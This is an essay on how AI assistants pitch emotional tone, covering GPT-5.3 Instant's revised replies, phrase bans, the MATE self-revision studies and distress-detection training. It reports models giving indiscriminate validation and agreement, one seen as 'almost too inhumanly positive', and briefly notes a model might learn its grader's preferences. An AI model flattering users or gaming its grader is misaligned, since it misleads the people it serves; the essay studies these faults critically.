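OpenAI published measurements of GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy but not of its tone. When it could search the web, the new model made up facts 26.8% less often than earlier ones on questions about subjects such as medicine and law. The evidence for its better tone was one pair of replies to the user who couldn't find love in San Francisco. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT can sound stilted in Japanese and Korean.

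By January 2026, ChatGPT's settings let users choose a basic style and turn characteristics such as warmth and emoji use up or down. The March announcement also mentions enthusiasm. These controls are a sensible response to differences in taste, since some people love the praise that others can't stand. They are less useful when one person wants different registers in different situations, such as sympathy after a bereavement but not when a router fails.

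The invented example of five grant letters shows why. The templated assistant's replies scored 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 for tone, when the news warranted −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so they missed by 1.4 points on average. A setting that makes every reply one point cooler lowers the average miss to 1.0, and no other uniform change does better. The reply to the final rejection is still two points too cheerful, and the reply to the full grant is now 1.5 points too flat. A model might interpret "less warm" as an instruction to cut only unnecessary warmth, but then the improvement would depend on the model's own judgement.

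### Why banning phrases isn't enough

A model can still express the same sentiment in other words after its developer removes a phrase. Each reassurance in the old San Francisco reply has a close equivalent in the new one, even though OpenAI wrote that the new model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unnecessary opening.

| Move | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that the user is defective | "you're not broken" | "not usually because there's something wrong with them" |
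| Point out that others struggle too | "it's not just you" | "A lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco" |
| Imply a compliment | "Even high-achieving, attractive, socially skilled people struggle here" | "it's harder for high-quality people" |
| Absolve the user at the end | "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "Not a personal failure" |

The new opening is better in one respect, because it presumes less about what the user fears. It denies a fault in people who date in San Francisco rather than in the user. But a later section, headed "You might not be the problem", returns to whether the user is at fault.

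The effect of banning a phrase depends on how the model arrives at its wording. Suppose a model opens half of its replies with reassurance (30% with "you're not broken", 12% with "it's not just you" and 8% with "this is really common") and goes straight to the answer in the other half. If banning the first phrase leaves the remaining openings in the same proportions, reassurance falls from 50% to 20/70, or 29%. But if the model has in effect settled on reassurance before it chooses the words, the banned phrase's share goes to the other two and reassurance stays at 50%. The second outcome is plausible because, in the experiments on Claude's emotion directions, a tone was already in place just before a reply began.

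Bans on phrases also have to be updated as new phrases appear. Both San Francisco replies end with an offer that begins "If you want", a phrase OpenAI set out to reduce in its update of 16 March. A rule about what the phrases do would last longer. For example, "Don't deny a fear that the user hasn't expressed" covers "you're not broken", "you're not a failure" and later variants. Such a rule is harder to enforce, because software can search for a phrase, but somebody has to read the user's message to tell whether it expresses the fear.

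### Having the model revise its replies

Hong and colleagues' two *MATE* experiments tested whether a model could correct its own tone. In both, young Korean adults and GPT-4o answered the same 33 increasingly personal questions. Beforehand, each participant completed a 17-item questionnaire about personality, values and interests. The researchers then gave the model a persona that copied the participant's answers, reversed them or used the midpoint of every scale. After every 11 questions, participants rated how close they felt to the model, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

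In the first study, 29 participants read the model's replies as it wrote them. They complained that it gave them the same validation whatever they disclosed. One said it felt like an AI that "simply agrees with everything I say".

In the second study, with 53 different participants, the model drafted each reply, checked it against a list of requirements and rewrote it if necessary before the participant saw it. Hong and colleagues meant this to make the tone more natural and the empathy less indiscriminate.

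| Measure | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Casual expressions (average score) | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Formal expressions | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Agreement markers, similar persona | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agreement markers, dissimilar persona | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Closeness after 11 questions (out of 7) | 2.26 | 2.87 |
| Participants with a similar persona who found the model too positive | 1 of 13 | 10 of 16 |

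The revised replies sounded more natural, and some participants were surprised at how much the model resembled a real person. But agreement markers, such as "that's right" and "me too", rose by 98% when the persona was similar and by 25% when it was dissimilar. One participant found the model "almost too inhumanly positive", and another compared it to Joy, the always cheerful character in *Inside Out*. When a student said that university was the hardest time of their life, the model replied that university could also be a time of growth and added that it was rooting for them.

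The extra closeness didn't last either. By the end of the 33 questions, the difference between the studies was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who had stopped after the first 11 questions would have concluded that the revision worked. An existing measure that scores empathy one reply at a time would not have revealed the problem, because its scores were similar whether participants found the model's empathy well judged or found it hollow or excessive.

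Hong and colleagues suspect that the cause was one of the requirements, which told the model to offer advice or empathy only when the participant's concern fitted its persona. Nearly every concern would fit a persona similar to the participant's. This explanation is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. Agreement markers rose more with the similar persona because they started lower, and they ended at the same level for both kinds of persona. If frequent agreement were enough to annoy people, participants with a dissimilar partner should have complained roughly as often, but the complaints came mostly from those with a similar one. Perhaps people find agreement harder to believe from a partner who already shares all their opinions.

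The size of the increase is also uncertain. The researchers measured agreement by counting words from a Korean word list, most of them casual forms. A model that switches to casual speech will use more of those words even if it agrees no more often than before. Two annotators who didn't see the list read 200 selected replies. After resolving their differences, they judged that 44% of the replies from the first study and 70% of those from the second expressed agreement. That supports a real increase, although the annotators' initial labels often differed (kappa was 0.40).

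The main weakness is that the researchers recruited a separate group for each study instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The rise in complaints from 1 in 13 to 10 in 16 is too large to put down to chance alone, but a more critical second group could have contributed to it.

The list of requirements was also a poor test of self-critique in general. The model had to address the participant informally, leave out full stops and avoid asking for the participant's opinion. It did not have to check whether its sympathy suited what the person had just said, and the ban on questions removed an obvious way to find out more. The experiment shows that a model can introduce a new fault while fixing its style, though a different list might produce better results.

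For example, the model could review its draft and keep an emotional sentence only if specific words in the user's message call for it or the situation would upset or please nearly anyone. In the templated reply about the rejected grant, this would remove "this is not a reflection of your worth" but keep a brief "I'm sorry". This is untested, and it would probably make the assistant miss some people who hide their distress.

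### Training the model to recognise the situation

A more ambitious remedy is to train a model to respond differently to different people. OpenAI said that in October 2025 it trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately and to respond in language that feels "supportive and grounding". ChatGPT also began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to this model when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, which picks a model automatically. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Instant now handled such conversations as well as its slower reasoning model.

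OpenAI carried out training for distress shortly before the complaints, which makes it more likely that such training contributed to GPT-5.2's tendency to soothe calm people, but doesn't prove it. The release notes give no figures for how often the model mistook a calm user for a distressed one. The notes on the later updates, which made the tone more measured, don't report whether the model then missed more people in distress. A developer needs both figures, because improving one can easily make the other worse.

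In the invented example where one message in 100 comes from someone in distress, the model would have to misread fewer than 1% of calm users as distressed for half of its soothing to be warranted. A cautious developer may not aim for that. If failing to comfort a distressed person is 50 times as bad as soothing a calm one, soothing is the better choice whenever the chance of distress is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, so most people in borderline cases will be calm.

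A model could vary its emotional support according to the user's apparent need. At a 2% or 10% chance of distress, it could answer the question and add a short, easily ignored sentence such as "That sounds like a frustrating week." It could save several sentences of comfort for people who have said they are struggling, and urgent directions to help for people who may be in danger. A false alarm would then add only one sentence to a calm user's answer, so the developer could keep the model sensitive to possible distress.

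Preference training would need a reward that distinguishes these cases. One could be built from notes like those Guo and Wolfe attached to their test conversations, because each note applies to one situation. For the rejection letter and the question "What does this mean?", the note might require a plain statement of the refusal and no remarks about the researcher's worth. If the researcher adds "I feel sick about it", the note might require the reply to acknowledge this first. Guo and Wolfe checked their notes by having people label sample replies and comparing the verdicts. They used the notes to test models and don't report training on them. A model trained this way might also learn the grader's preferences.

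The available results on matching tone to context are mixed. Models that Shi and colleagues trained to match their tone to the kind of request were more honest under pressure than models trained to be uniformly warm. But GPT-4o-mini responded worse to people who had shared something personal when it was told to keep its warmth for emotional topics, and so did Gemini 3.8 Flash when it was told to put accuracy first. Models seem to overapply instructions to hold back, much as they overapply instructions to be warm.

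### Asking what the user wants

An assistant that can't tell what kind of support someone wants can ask. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user mentions feeling a bit sad. In the approved reply, the assistant says it's sorry to hear that, asks whether they want to talk about it, and offers a distraction as an alternative. The question takes little effort to answer and leaves the assistant free to give either kind of support.

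OpenAI advises its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt the task while asking. For tone, this means a question is worthwhile only if the answer would change the reply. Someone whose router has failed needs instructions either way. But someone who writes, "I've just been turned down and I feel sick about it," might want company, an explanation of the reviewers' comments or a plan for resubmitting, and the assistant can't tell which. It could say, "I'm sorry, that's a rotten thing to get. Do you want to go through the reviews now, or leave them for today?"

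Questions can become a template too, as GPT-4o's repeated proposals to move on to the next question did in the first *MATE* study.
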